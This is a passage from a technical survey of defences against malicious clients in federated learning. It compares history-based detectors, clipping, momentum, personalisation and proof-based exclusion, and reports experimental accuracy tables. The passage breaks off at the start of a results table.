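A record of updates is better suited to catching subtle attackers. In the earlier ALIE example, the honest updates had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.16. The attacker sent 0.84, which is one standard deviation below the mean and unremarkable in a single round. If the honest clients' deviations are fresh random noise each round and the attacker always sends 0.84, the attacker's total after 100 rounds is 16 below the expected 100. An honest client's deviations partly cancel. Their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the client's total grows with the square root of the number of rounds and reaches only 0.16 × √100 = 1.6. The attacker's total is therefore ten standard deviations below the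 expected total.

The same holds for models with many parameters. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) restates the inequality that makes this precise. Let X_1, …, X_T be the errors in an honest client's updates. If each has length at most M and averages zero given the earlier ones, then with probability at least 1 − p,

‖X_1 + … + X_T‖ ≤ M √(2T ln(2/p))

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. With M = 1 and p = 1%, it is about 3.26 × √T. An attacker that adds a bias of 0.3 in a fixed direction each round accumulates a total bias of 0.3 × T. After 100 rounds, the total is 30, still below the bound of 32.6. After 400 rounds, it is 120, above the bound of about 65.

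*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) uses this difference to build a filter. In each round, every machine calculates a gradient from one fresh random example, and the server keeps a running average of each machine's gradients. After k rounds, an honest machine's average should lie within about 1/√k of the true average gradient, ignoring constants and logarithms. The server permanently removes any machine whose average is further away. Training does not have to restart, because the proof allows for the damage the machine did before its removal.

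A cleverer attacker could push the model one way early in training and the other way later, so that its errors cancel in the running average. Alistarh and colleagues therefore added a second test, which multiplies each gradient by the distance and direction the model has moved since the start. Errors that cancel in the running average may not cancel in this test. An attacker can still pass both tests, but they proved that it would then have a negligible effect on accuracy.

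For convex problems (those with a bowl-shaped error function), the number of rounds needed to bring the error down to ε is, again up to constants and logarithms,

1/ε + 1/(mε²) + α²/ε²

where m is the number of machines and α is the Byzantine share. The last term is the cost of the attackers, and Alistarh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid it. With 100 machines, 10 of them Byzantine, it equals the second term, which is the usual cost of random sampling. Doubling the number of attackers makes it four times as large.

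*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested the original filter on a neural network, where the training problem is not convex, and found that a simple attack could make the filter remove most of the honest machines. Its replacement, SafeguardSGD, adds up each machine's gradients over a short window and a long one. The short window is used to prove that the error keeps falling, and the long one to prove that training does not stall at a saddle point, a flat region from which the error could still fall.

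In each window, the server looks for a reference machine whose total is within a threshold of the totals of more than half of the machines. It then removes every machine whose total is more than twice the threshold from the reference total. This cannot remove an honest machine as long as all honest totals are within one threshold of each other, which the inequality makes very likely. Byzantine machines are a minority, so at least one of the machines near the reference is honest. That machine's total is within one threshold of the reference total and of every other honest total, so every honest total is within two thresholds of the reference total.

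Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ten machines, four of them Byzantine. Training on the honest machines alone reached 91.7% accuracy. The variance attack in the table is ALIE with a shift of 0.3 standard deviations. In the delayed-gradient attack, the Byzantine machines send gradients from 1,000 steps earlier. In the tailored attack, they send reversed gradients at 0.6 times their normal size, small enough to stay within SafeguardSGD's thresholds.

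| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median | Krum (three attackers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance (ALIE) | 91.8% | 22.0% | 21.4% | 22.4% |
| Sign flipping | 92.1% | 59.7% | 22.0% | 70.9% |
| Label flipping | 92.4% | 83.1% | 31.9% | 83.5% |
| Delayed gradient | 91.4% | 74.4% | 29.4% | 79.3% |
| Tailored to SafeguardSGD | 89.3% | 23.1% | 21.4% | 28.7% |

These results are the best evidence for keeping a record. The variance attack defeats every rule that judges one round at a time, but SafeguardSGD removes all four attackers and loses no accuracy. In another test, the attackers behaved honestly for half a pass through the data before starting the variance attack. Their totals then began to grow in proportion to time, and the server soon caught them. SafeguardSGD caught no one under label flipping, delayed gradients or the tailored attack. Accuracy stayed good under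 the first two because the bad gradients did little damage, but it fell by about two percentage points under the tailored attack.

The experiment's conditions are favourable. The thresholds have to come from a trial run on a machine known to be honest, and the proof assumes that every honest machine's gradient has the same expected value. This assumption is realistic in a data centre but not in a federation of hospitals. If the honest client at 0.8 in the ALIE example sends that value every round because of its data, its total after 100 rounds is 20 below the expected value, and it looks worse than the attacker.

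Allen-Zhu and colleagues also note that rules without a record have one theoretical advantage. They assume only that the number of attackers in each round is limited, so different machines can be Byzantine at different times. A record requires every participant to keep the same identity. The server can partly remedy this by clearing the record and readmitting everyone at regular intervals. In their experiment, SafeguardSGD still withstood the variance attack when the server did this every six passes through the data. Clearing the record also lets a machine return after a temporary fault, so its data are not permanently lost.

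### Comparing each client with its own past

The concentration filters compare each client's total with the other clients' totals. A server can instead check whether a client's updates are consistent with that client's earlier ones, which seems fairer to a client whose updates are always unusual.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, built a detector on this idea. If an honest client calculates its gradient from the same data each time, the gradient should change only because the model has changed. The server predicts client i's next gradient as

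ĝ_i(t) = g_i(t−1) + H × (w_t − w_{t−1})

where g_i(t−1) is the client's previous gradient, w_t − w_{t−1} is the latest change in the model's parameters, and H is an estimate of how quickly gradients change as the parameters change. The client's suspicion score is the average distance between its predicted and actual gradients over the previous N rounds.

Suppose an atypical client sent a gradient of 2.2 in the previous round, H is 0.5, and the model's one parameter has since moved by −0.4. The server predicts 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0. If the client sends 2.0, its prediction error is zero, even if every other client sends about 1. But to save computation, the server estimates a single H for all clients from past changes in the shared model. If the true H for this client's data is 1.5, the client honestly sends 1.6 and its error is 0.4. So the method may penalise a client whose gradients change at an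 unusual rate, though it does not penalise one just because its gradients are far from the others.

The server next checks statistically whether the suspicion scores form more than one cluster. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups, labels the group with the higher average score malicious, removes it and restarts training from the beginning. An honest client wrongly labelled malicious is therefore excluded from the whole run. If the honest clients' scores form two clusters, the procedure could remove one of those clusters even when there is no attacker.

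*RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces passive prediction with an active test. In a test round, the server scales a client's previous update to length one, changes its direction by up to about 18 degrees, and sends it back as if it were the new aggregate. An honest client trains from there as usual, and its response should still point towards a better fit to its own data. An attacker that calculates its update from other clients' updates should respond more erratically.

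The server measures the cosine similarity S between the test update and the response, and the length L of the response. The abnormality is −S × L if S is negative and −S / L otherwise, so a long response in the opposite direction has the highest abnormality. The server multiplies the abnormality by 0.1 and subtracts the result from the client's trust score, which starts at 1. For example, a response with S = −0.5 and L = 2 has an abnormality of 1 and lowers the score by 0.1. Ten such responses reduce the score to zero, and the server excludes the client from then on. Trust can rise again only after a period of good behaviour, such as ten consecutive rounds.

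Until a client is excluded, its weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its trust score. A client whose trust has fallen to 0.1 still has about 41% of the weight of a client at the starting score, so most of the protection against a persistent attacker comes from eventually excluding it.

Yan and colleagues compared RECESS with FLDetector under the Min-Max attack, in which attackers do as much damage as they can while keeping their updates about as close to the honest ones as the honest ones are to each other. In the uneven versions of CIFAR-10, each image has a 50% or 80% chance of going to the group of clients that specialises in its class. FEMNIST consists of characters handwritten by many people.

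| Data | FLDetector | RECESS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly mixed | 51.8% | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% specialised | 55.1% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% specialised | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| FEMNIST | 56.2% | 78.5% |

FLDetector's accuracy falls to 1.8% on the most uneven data. That figure is odd, because random guessing would score 10%, but other researchers have found the same weakness. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers accurately and attributed this to differences between clients' data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often misclassify honest clients, especially when attackers with different goals are present. All three papers propose competing methods, so their researchers had a reason to look for FLDetector's failures. Zhang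 and colleagues' own tests on three datasets were much more favourable.

RECESS does better. With no attack, its accuracy was within one percentage point of plain averaging on all four datasets. This suggests that it discards little useful data, although model accuracy is only indirect evidence of how the server treats atypical clients.

These detectors are in tension with the concentration filters. SafeguardSGD treats a steady deviation from the other clients as a sign of an attack, whereas FLDetector and RECESS treat steadiness as a sign of honesty. An honest client whose data are always unusual fails SafeguardSGD's test but has a better chance of passing the other two. However, an attacker that trains as instructed on false labels produces gradients that are just as consistent as an honest client's.

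In Yan and colleagues' experiments, RECESS reached only 44.2% accuracy under label flipping on CIFAR-10, barely better than the 41.5% of plain averaging. When the server used a median in place of RECESS's weighted average, accuracy rose to 61.5%. The median also cut the success rate of a backdoor attack from 100% to zero. This kind of attack teaches the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an input contains a hidden trigger. In these cases, the server needed the comparison with other clients that RECESS was meant to replace.

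### Combining several signals

Recent systems try to avoid this by combining several kinds of evidence. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) calculates each client's reputation from three signals. The first is the cosine similarity between the client's update and a moving average of its earlier updates, which resembles FLDetector's consistency check. The second is the update's distance from the current round's average. Its score is 1 up to a distance of 2.5 and then falls exponentially, to 0.37 at 4.5. The third depends on how regularly the client takes part and how much its response time varies, so a phone with poor reception loses reputation on this signal even if all its updates are good.

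The server gives more weight to signals that currently separate trusted clients from suspicious ones. It also raises the threshold for trust as the model settles and lowers it when many clients look suspicious. A client whose reputation is below half the threshold has no influence in that round. The server weights the other clients by reputation and amount of data, which Younesi and colleagues call soft exclusion.

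In FLARE, a client's reputation rises by 0.05 after each round if its behaviour was acceptable and falls by 0.15 if it was suspicious. One suspicious round cancels three good ones, so a client loses reputation on average if the server finds it suspicious in more than a quarter of rounds. AFA is more lenient, since its blocking rule concerns clients that fail the test at least half the time. It is unclear how much FLARE's adjustments matter, though, because in the published algorithm the server recalculates each participating client's reputation from the three signals every round, which appears to overwrite them.

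Younesi and colleagues ran FLARE with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each of 200 rounds. When the attackers sent random noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.2% with 5% of clients attacking and 85.1% with 30% attacking. The researchers then removed one component at a time to measure its contribution.

| Component removed | Average loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Soft exclusion | 8.4 |
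| Combination of several signals | 7.6 |
| Adaptive threshold | 5.9 |
| Distance from the current round's average | 5.6 |
| Gradual changes in reputation | 4.5 |
| Consistency with the client's own past | 4.2 |
| Participation and response times | 2.8 |

Every component helped, including those that rely on a client's history. But the most useful signal was the distance from the current round's average, which needs no record. Removing soft exclusion caused the largest loss, and soft exclusion determines how the server uses a reputation rather than how it calculates one.

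FLARE was much weaker against ALIE. With 20% of clients attacking, it reached 86.3% accuracy on MNIST but only 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Younesi and colleagues also report F1 scores, which for attacker detection combine the share of flagged clients that are attackers with the share of attackers that are flagged. The F1 scores under ALIE match these accuracies exactly, and the paper gives F1 scores even for runs with no attackers to detect. They may therefore measure how well the model classifies images rather than how well FLARE detects attackers.

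Several differences may explain why FLARE failed against ALIE when SafeguardSGD withstood it on CIFAR-10. The attack settings differed, and FLARE's tests used data split unevenly across clients, with a Dirichlet α of 0.3 in the F1 results. FLARE also had far less history for each client. SafeguardSGD's machines all reported at every step, while each of FLARE's clients would take part in about 20 of the 200 rounds if the server chose them evenly. Over 20 reports, the ratio of a steady bias to random noise grows to only about 4.5 times its value in a single report.

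Short records are also a problem for methods that count verdicts. AFA needs about six bad reports to block even an attacker that fails every test. At FLARE's rate of participation, a client takes 60 rounds on average to send six reports. In the federation that Maric and Abbas studied, where each client has a 2% chance of joining a given round, it would take 300 rounds.

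## The case for limiting influence instead of excluding

Judging clients by their past updates takes many rounds when they rarely report, and a wrong judgment can exclude an honest client. A third approach limits how far any client can move the model, so the server does not need to identify the malicious ones.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose that no honest update is longer than ρ. The server clips every longer update to length ρ, keeping its direction, and then averages all the updates. This leaves the honest updates unchanged. If a share δ of the clients is Byzantine, their combined contribution to the average has a length of at most δρ, whatever they send. For ten attackers among 100 clients, that limit is a tenth of ρ.

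### Centred clipping

Honest updates largely point the same way, so a limit on total length leaves attackers plenty of room. Centred clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed, limits each update's distance from a reference point v instead. The reference point is normally the previous round's aggregate. The server calculates

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (x_i − v) × min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

where x_i is client i's update and τ is the clipping radius. An update within the radius counts in full, and a more distant one pulls as hard as an update at distance τ. The server can repeat the step from the new v, but one step was often enough in practice.

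The table shows one step for the six clients from the Krum example, with v = 1.2, τ = 0.5 and the attacker sending −43.

| Client | Update | Difference from v | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| E (atypical) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| F (attacker) | −43 | −44.2 | −0.5 |

The clipped differences add up to −0.5, or −0.08 when divided by six, so the aggregate moves from 1.2 to 1.12. Under the subtle attack, where the attacker sends 1.0, the aggregate is 1.17. That is closer to the honest average of 1.3 than Krum, the median or the trimmed mean came, partly because the starting point of 1.2 was already close. Clipping also preserves half of E's influence, whereas Krum excluded E entirely.

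Wang and colleagues proved that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows with the square of distance up to the clipping radius and linearly beyond it. The radius therefore determines how much influence distant clients keep. A very large radius gives the ordinary average, while a very small one gives a result that approaches the geometric median.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi tested centred clipping on handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before and no attackers. As in their bucketing experiment, models trained with Krum and the two medians learned only the most common digits, so their accuracy was only about 75%. The imbalance did not affect models trained with centred clipping, because centred clipping shortens the gradients from rare digits without discarding them. However, they shuffled the data and divided it equally among 16 machines,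 so the test included rare examples but no atypical clients.

Their proof covers Byzantine shares of up to 10%, and its error bound has a constant of 4,000. Wang and colleagues extended the guarantee to any share below one half. With 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, their robustness coefficient κ is about 6.2, better than Krum's 8.7 but worse than the trimmed mean's 3.9. The result assumes a radius that depends on the honest clients' variance and average, which the server does not have.

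### Small biases that accumulate

Clipping limits the damage in one round, but training may last thousands of rounds. The ALIE attack hides a small bias within the normal variation among honest updates. It cut accuracy sharply on CIFAR-10 when Karimireddy, He and Jaggi used centred clipping without information from earlier rounds. They proved that every aggregation rule that ignores earlier rounds has the same weakness.

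The proof concerns rules whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' names in every round. Any rule that looks only at the current round belongs to this class. For each such rule there is a training problem on which the expected error never falls below the order of

δσ²/μ

where σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and μ measures how sharply the error function curves. The flatter the function, the larger the error that remains.

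A simplified example shows why it helps the server to know which client sent each value. Suppose 100 honest clients each have a 10% chance per round of drawing an unusual sample, and send 10 if they do and 0 otherwise. The true average is 1. Now suppose instead that 20 of the 100 clients are attackers. The honest clients always send 0, so their average is 0, but about ten of the attackers send 10 each round, with the number varying as it would by chance. The server receives about ninety 0s and ten 10s in both cases, so if it can't identify the senders, its estimate must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them, round after round. If it can identify them, it could notice that the 10s always come from the same 20 clients.

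As with SafeguardSGD, identifying clients helps only if they keep the same identities across rounds and the honest ones draw from the same data. If the Byzantine clients could change each round, the same limit would apply to every algorithm.

### Momentum instead of verdicts

SafeguardSGD responds to accumulating biases by tracking each machine's total and removing outliers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi describe permanent removal as "a decision of high risk" and propose worker momentum instead. Each client keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that average to the server:

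m_i(new) = β × m_i(old) + (1 − β) × g_i

Here g_i is the client's latest gradient and β is a number below one. Allouah and colleagues used β = 0.9 in their experiment.

In the earlier ALIE example, the attacker sent 0.84, one standard deviation (0.16) below the honest mean. If the honest clients' deviations are independent from round to round, momentum with β = 0.9 eventually reduces their standard deviation to about 0.04. An attacker that still sends 0.84 is then more than four standard deviations below the mean. To remain as inconspicuous as before, it has to reduce its bias from 0.16 to about 0.04, so it does less harm even if the server never identifies it.

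The method uses history to reduce noise, without judging any client. Each client keeps its own history, and the server stores only the last aggregate. One step of centred clipping is also compatible with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server learn the combined update without seeing individual ones. A server that scores clients individually would normally have to give up that protection.

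Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that momentum combined with a suitable robust rule lets the error keep falling, provided that all honest clients draw from the same data. After T rounds, the average squared gradient is of the order of

√( (σ²/T) × (1/n + δ) )

With 100 clients, making 10 of them Byzantine raises 1/n + δ from 0.01 to 0.11, so training needs about 11 times as many rounds to reach the same error. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 machines, momentum helped nearly every aggregation rule. Centred clipping performed best in almost every test and came very close to matching attack-free training under the ALIE and inner-product manipulation attacks.

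### Rounds with few participants

When the server samples only a few clients, attackers can make up the majority in a round, but clipping still limits their influence on the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests a shift-back attack, in which attackers wait until they have a majority and then send the difference between the model's starting parameters and its current ones, pulling the model back towards its starting point. On unevenly divided MNIST data with 20 clients, five of them malicious, none of the robust rules tested withstood this attack without clipping.

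*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* instead prevents the attackers from ever forming a majority. The server stores each client's latest momentum and applies a robust rule to all n vectors in every round, including those from clients that did not take part. If attackers make up 20% of the population, they make up 20% of the rule's inputs, even when every participant in a round is an attacker.

Old momentum describes an old model, so the server gradually shrinks it. If each client takes part with probability p and α is the weight of a new gradient, then

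- a participating client's momentum becomes (1 − αp) × m_i + α × g_i,
- an absent client's momentum becomes (1 − αp) × m_i.

With α = 0.5 and p = 0.1, stored momentum shrinks by 5% a round, so if a client was last heard from ten rounds ago, about 60% of its stored momentum remains. On average, the calculation matches ordinary momentum with a weight of αp on new gradients.

The paper tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 20% of them Byzantine and 10% taking part in a typical round. Byzantine clients formed a majority in a round during the first pass through the data, and ordinary robust aggregation collapsed. Delayed momentum stayed stable and usually gave the best accuracy when the robust rule was centred clipping, but it did poorly with some other rules. But the theoretical guarantee covers far fewer Byzantine clients than the experiment had. In a simple case, with a typical robust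 rule and 10% participation, it requires a Byzantine share below about 0.2%, a hundredth of the share tested.

The method also gives up some of momentum's privacy advantage, because the server must store a vector for every client. These vectors are a record of updates in the sense of the previous section, but the server never uses them to score or exclude anyone. Storing them helps atypical clients that rarely report, since their data can influence every round, not only the few they join.

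### Weights that shrink without a cut-off

A server can also limit influence by giving doubtful clients less weight. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, start from a problem that Blanchard and colleagues had set aside as too expensive, which is to find the n − f updates that lie closest together. Instead of choosing one group, their method estimates the probability π_k that each client k is honest and weights its update by π_k. The server alternates between two steps until the numbers settle:

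1. It calculates the weighted average of the updates and their weighted variance.
2. It recalculates each probability as π_k = 1 / (1 + r/L_k), where r is the current estimate of the odds that a client is malicious and L_k is the likelihood of the client's update under a bell curve around the average.

Suppose the server currently estimates that 20% of clients are malicious, so r = 0.25, and we scale the likelihood to 1 at the centre of the curve. A client at the centre gets a weight of 0.8. A client two standard deviations away gets 0.35, and one four standard deviations away about 0.001. The weight never reaches zero, but a client far enough from the centre has almost no influence.

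The method estimates the number of attackers, so the server does not have to specify in advance how many to tolerate. It also treats each round separately, whereas Muñoz-González and colleagues use a Beta distribution to accumulate verdicts across rounds.

Karakulev and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, eight of them malicious. Under sign flipping, their method and Multi-Krum both reached 88% accuracy, compared with about 64% for the coordinate-wise median. In a separate backdoor test, their method and Multi-Krum held the attack's success rate to 8%, against 96% or more for the medians and the trimmed mean. Multi-Krum needed to know how many updates to keep, and their method has the advantage of not needing this information. But the most uneven data in these tests had a Dirichlet α of 0.5, which is mild compared with the 0.1 in other studies, and overall accuracy does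 not measure how much weight the unusual honest clients received.

Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, guarantee every client a positive weight by design. They study lenders that train a model together, one of which deliberately makes it discriminate between demographic groups while preserving its accuracy. Each client reports a score F_k between 0 and 1, the gap between two groups in how often its local model correctly recognises positive cases. Its weight is

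ω_k = (η − F_k) / Σ (η − F_j)

where η is slightly above 1, so the numerator is always positive. Suppose that three clients have scores of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22. With η = 1.01, the first gets 9% of the weight, and with η = 1.32 it gets 18%. The server also clips the updates, because a client with little weight could otherwise send a huge one.

On Taiwanese credit data, a subtle attacker that gave up less than one percentage point of accuracy received 20% of the weight, compared with 33% under equal weighting. On US income data, the weaker attackers received slightly more than a third, because the honest clients' models were already so unequal that an attacker's looked comparatively fair. The formula sets weights by score regardless of intent, so an honest lender whose local data produce a large gap loses weight just as an attacker does. The remaining weight can be tiny. One attacker on German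 credit data kept 0.5%, and an honest client with the same score would have kept the same amount.

The method also depends entirely on clients reporting their scores truthfully, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. A malicious client that falsely reports a score of zero receives the largest possible weight.

### A separate model for each client

Personalisation limits the shared model's influence on each client, not the reverse. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Ditto* that fairness and robustness compete when all clients must use a single model. Methods for performance fairness give extra weight to clients with high error, which often include corrupted ones. Robust rules filter out rare but informative updates. Because differences between clients' data cause both problems, *Ditto* proposes letting clients' models differ too.

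In Ditto, the clients train a shared model w as usual, and each client k also trains its own model v_k by minimising

F_k(v_k) + (λ/2) × ‖v_k − w‖²

where F_k measures the model's error on the client's own data. With λ = 0 the client learns alone, and a very large λ forces it to use the shared model. Suppose that one parameter's best value for an atypical client is 2.2, that its error function is half the squared distance from that value, and that the shared model has 1.06. With λ = 1 the client settles on 1.63, and with λ = 0.1 on 2.10. If an attack drags the shared value to −6.08, the results are −1.94 and 1.45, so a small λ protects the client much better.

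With a small λ, a client also learns less from the others. In a simple statistical model without attackers, Li and colleagues showed that the best λ is the variance of the noise in a client's own estimate divided by the variance of the true values across clients. Clients should therefore rely more on the shared model when they have little data and less when they differ widely from one another. Adding attackers to the model lowers the best λ.

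In tests of Ditto on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, some clients trained on false labels. The table shows average accuracy on honest clients, with the standard deviation across those clients in brackets, both in percentage points.

| Method | No attack | 50% corrupted | 80% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 91.1 (8) | 85.5 (10) | 75.3 (13) |
| Shared model, trained for performance fairness | 90.9 (7) | 63.7 (13) | 54.7 (11) |
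| Local training only | 87.6 (10) | 87.6 (11) | 87.9 (10) |
| Ditto | 94.3 (6) | 93.7 (7) | 90.7 (10) |

The second row shows the conflict between fairness and robustness. Training for fairness made little difference to accuracy without an attack but lowered it by over 20 points with one. Ditto was more accurate than every alternative at each level of corruption, and its results were at least as even.

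Li and colleagues assumed that clients could tell whether an attack was strong and choose λ accordingly, which favored Ditto somewhat. Stronger attacks also removed the benefit of collaborating. On FEMNIST, when 20% of clients sent greatly enlarged malicious updates, Ditto reached 61.3% accuracy and purely local training reached 62.0%.

These results concern performance fairness. A hospital with unusual patients may get a good personal model even if the server ignores all its updates, provided it has enough data. But a clinic with only a few such patients has to rely on a shared model that never learned from the hospital's cases.

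### When plain averaging does better

Some researchers go further and question whether the server needs a robust rule at all. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied attackers that can falsify their labels but otherwise train as instructed. Their example is a secure email system in which hackers control some accounts and mark spam as legitimate, but cannot alter the software that calculates the updates.

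False labels can change a gradient only by a limited amount. Let A be the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average, and ξ the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and that average. Plain averaging leaves an error on the order of δ²A², while a robust rule's error depends on ξ, because the rule may discard honest clients. When each honest client holds a single class of data that no other client has, A and ξ are of similar size. Poisoned clients then don't stand out from honest ones, and removing outliers does more harm than good.

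The next table compares the orders of error in that situation, leaving out constants.

| Rule | Remaining error | 10% poisoned | 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ²ξ² | 0.01 ξ² | 0.16 ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 ξ² | 4 ξ² |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1 ξ² | 0.4 ξ² |

No practical algorithm can achieve a lower order of error than plain averaging here. Experiments with ten clients, one of them poisoned, agreed with the theory. When each client held a single class, plain averaging gave the best accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the data were evenly mixed, it was clearly the worst choice for a simple model on MNIST. In a further MNIST test that varied heterogeneity, plain averaging did best at every attack strength when the Dirichlet α was 0.01, and at all but the highest attack strength when α was 0.03.

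The result therefore holds only when heterogeneity is extreme and attackers cannot send arbitrary updates. A single client that can send anything still defeats plain averaging. The server could limit attackers by clipping updates at a radius wide enough to leave every honest update unchanged. This would be the simple scheme from the start of this section, and its squared error is also of the order of δ² times the square of the permitted distance. But to set the radius, the server would need to know how far the most atypical honest client's update is from the others.

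### What atypical clients still lose

Limiting clients' influence can still treat them unfairly, but the unfairness is partial and varies in degree. Under centred clipping, a client at distance d from the reference point keeps a fraction τ/d of its influence if d exceeds τ. In the worked example, E keeps half. A client twice as far away would keep a quarter, and would lose about as much in every round if its data never changed.

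A wider radius helps attackers as well. If the server doubles τ to 1.0 in that example, E's update counts in full, but the attacker's pull also doubles. The two changes cancel, so the aggregate stays at 1.12. If the server repeats the step until the aggregate settles, either radius gives 1.075, the average of A, B, C and D. E's pull then only offsets the attacker's, and the result would be the same if E had sent 50 instead of 2.2.

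Momentum can put E at a greater disadvantage. It reduces the noise in the typical clients' updates and so draws them together, but it cannot remove a difference that comes from E's data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi recommend shrinking the radius as the noise falls, and with β = 0.9 they make it ten times smaller. At a radius of 0.05 instead of 0.5, E would keep 5% of its influence. Their theory assumes that honest clients have the same data, so a server with heterogeneous clients would have reason to keep the radius wider and accept more influence from attackers.

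Clipping affects many honest updates. Trivedi and colleagues set their limit at the 90th percentile of honest update lengths in a trial without attackers, which should clip about one honest update in ten. In the experiments, it clipped between 9% and 31% of them, depending on the aggregation rule, with a median of 12.5%. These are pooled rates, so they don't show whether the same clients were clipped each time. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* reports that, without attackers, an earlier method that relies on clipping was less accurate than plain averaging and every other method tested. The paper attributes this to bias from clipping.

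Wang and colleagues object to clipping for the opposite reason, that it leaves attackers too much influence. An attacker's update keeps pulling with strength τ however remote it is, and the resulting bias grows with heterogeneity and the Byzantine share. If all the attackers pull in the same direction, Wang and colleagues' formula gives a squared error of f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance, which equals the unavoidable minimum from the section on single-round rules. Clipping has this error even when the attackers are so remote that the server could safely ignore them.

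Their alternative gives full weight to every update within the radius and none to the rest, so it excludes clients again. With the six clients, a radius of 1.0 and the attacker at −43, it removes the attacker completely. If the server starts from 1.2, E lies just within the radius and the aggregate settles on 1.3, the honest average. If the server starts from 1.1, E lies just outside the radius, so the server drops E and the aggregate settles on 1.075.

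## The case for permanent exclusion only on proof

Wang and colleagues' rule can drop client E in one round and readmit it in the next. Some defences that keep a record use the same kind of evidence to exclude clients permanently. AFA, for example, permanently blocks clients that fail its similarity test too often. It records how often a client fails but not why, and an honest hospital with unusual patients might fail as often as an attacker.

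A fourth approach bases the response to a suspect client on the kind of evidence against it. A statistical anomaly supports only an inference about the client, so any action taken because of it should be reversible. Permanent removal requires proof, meaning evidence that no client following the rules could have produced.

The distinction between proven and suspected faults predates federated learning. In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), networked machines keep tamper-evident logs of their messages and check one another's logs. Suppose a machine with 10 units of storage to lend grants 8 to one machine and 5 to another. Its signed messages prove the fault, and the other machines can expose it. If it stops answering, they can only suspect it, because its messages might just be delayed, and they withdraw the suspicion once it responds.

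### How PoCQ separates proof from suspicion

Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, applied this idea to federated learning without a server. In PoCQ (Proof of Contribution Quality), clients check one another's updates and record the results on a shared ledger. Each round has four main steps:

1. Each client trains and publishes a hash of its update, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the update does. It also publishes the update's length within each of the model's four weight matrices.
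2. Once everyone has published, the client reveals the full update to between four and six other clients, its validators. The ledger determines who they are, so no client can choose its own.
3. Each validator compares the update with the median of the other updates it holds. It votes against the update if at least two of the four lengths are more than 2.5 times or less than a tenth of the median length. It also votes against an update that points away from the median direction (a cosine similarity below −0.1). It publishes the vote with the numbers behind it.
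4. The clients remove anyone whom the ledger proves to have broken the rules. They then count the remaining votes, weighted by the validators' reputations, and average the updates that win more than half of the weight.

Five findings count as proof: a revealed update does not match its hash, a revealed update does not match the published lengths, a client resubmitted one of its own earlier updates, a client copied an update that another client published first, or a validator's vote contradicts the published numbers.

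Anyone can recheck the lengths, but rechecking the direction test requires the updates. A client whose update loses the vote can therefore challenge a validator, which must then disclose the updates it used, and this sacrifices some privacy. Only the rejected client can bring a challenge, so a validator that invents a favourable direction score for an attacker is unlikely to face one.

A client whose update is merely anomalous loses reputation. Reputation starts at 0.5 and stays fixed for five warm-up rounds. After that,

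R_new = 0.9 × R + 0.1 if the clients accept the update, or 0.9 × R − 0.1 if they reject it

with R kept between 0 and 1. Three rejections in a row take a new client from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.215 and 0.094. PoCQ suspends a client for five rounds when its reputation falls below 0.1, and then readmits it at 0.5. Further suspensions last 10, 20 and 40 rounds. A client that has built its reputation up to 1 can survive five consecutive rejections, but not six.

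### What PoCQ caught

Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ on images of colon tissue with 20 clients, four of them attackers, over 50 rounds. The data were moderately uneven (a Dirichlet α of 0.5). They compared PoCQ with VBFL and LBFL, two earlier serverless systems in which validators retrain each update on their own data. The table pools five runs, each with a different attack.

| System | Attackers excluded at least once | Honest clients excluded at least once | Honest updates left out |
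|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 1.1% |
| VBFL | 12 of 20 | 25 of 80 | 7.7% |
| LBFL | 12 of 20 | 42 of 80 | 76.5% |

PoCQ excluded far fewer honest clients but missed more attackers. Its detection rate depended heavily on the attack. In the Fang attack, attackers optimise their updates against a copy of the defence.

| Attack | Attackers' updates that PoCQ kept out | Accuracy with PoCQ | Accuracy with plain averaging |
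|---|---|---|---|
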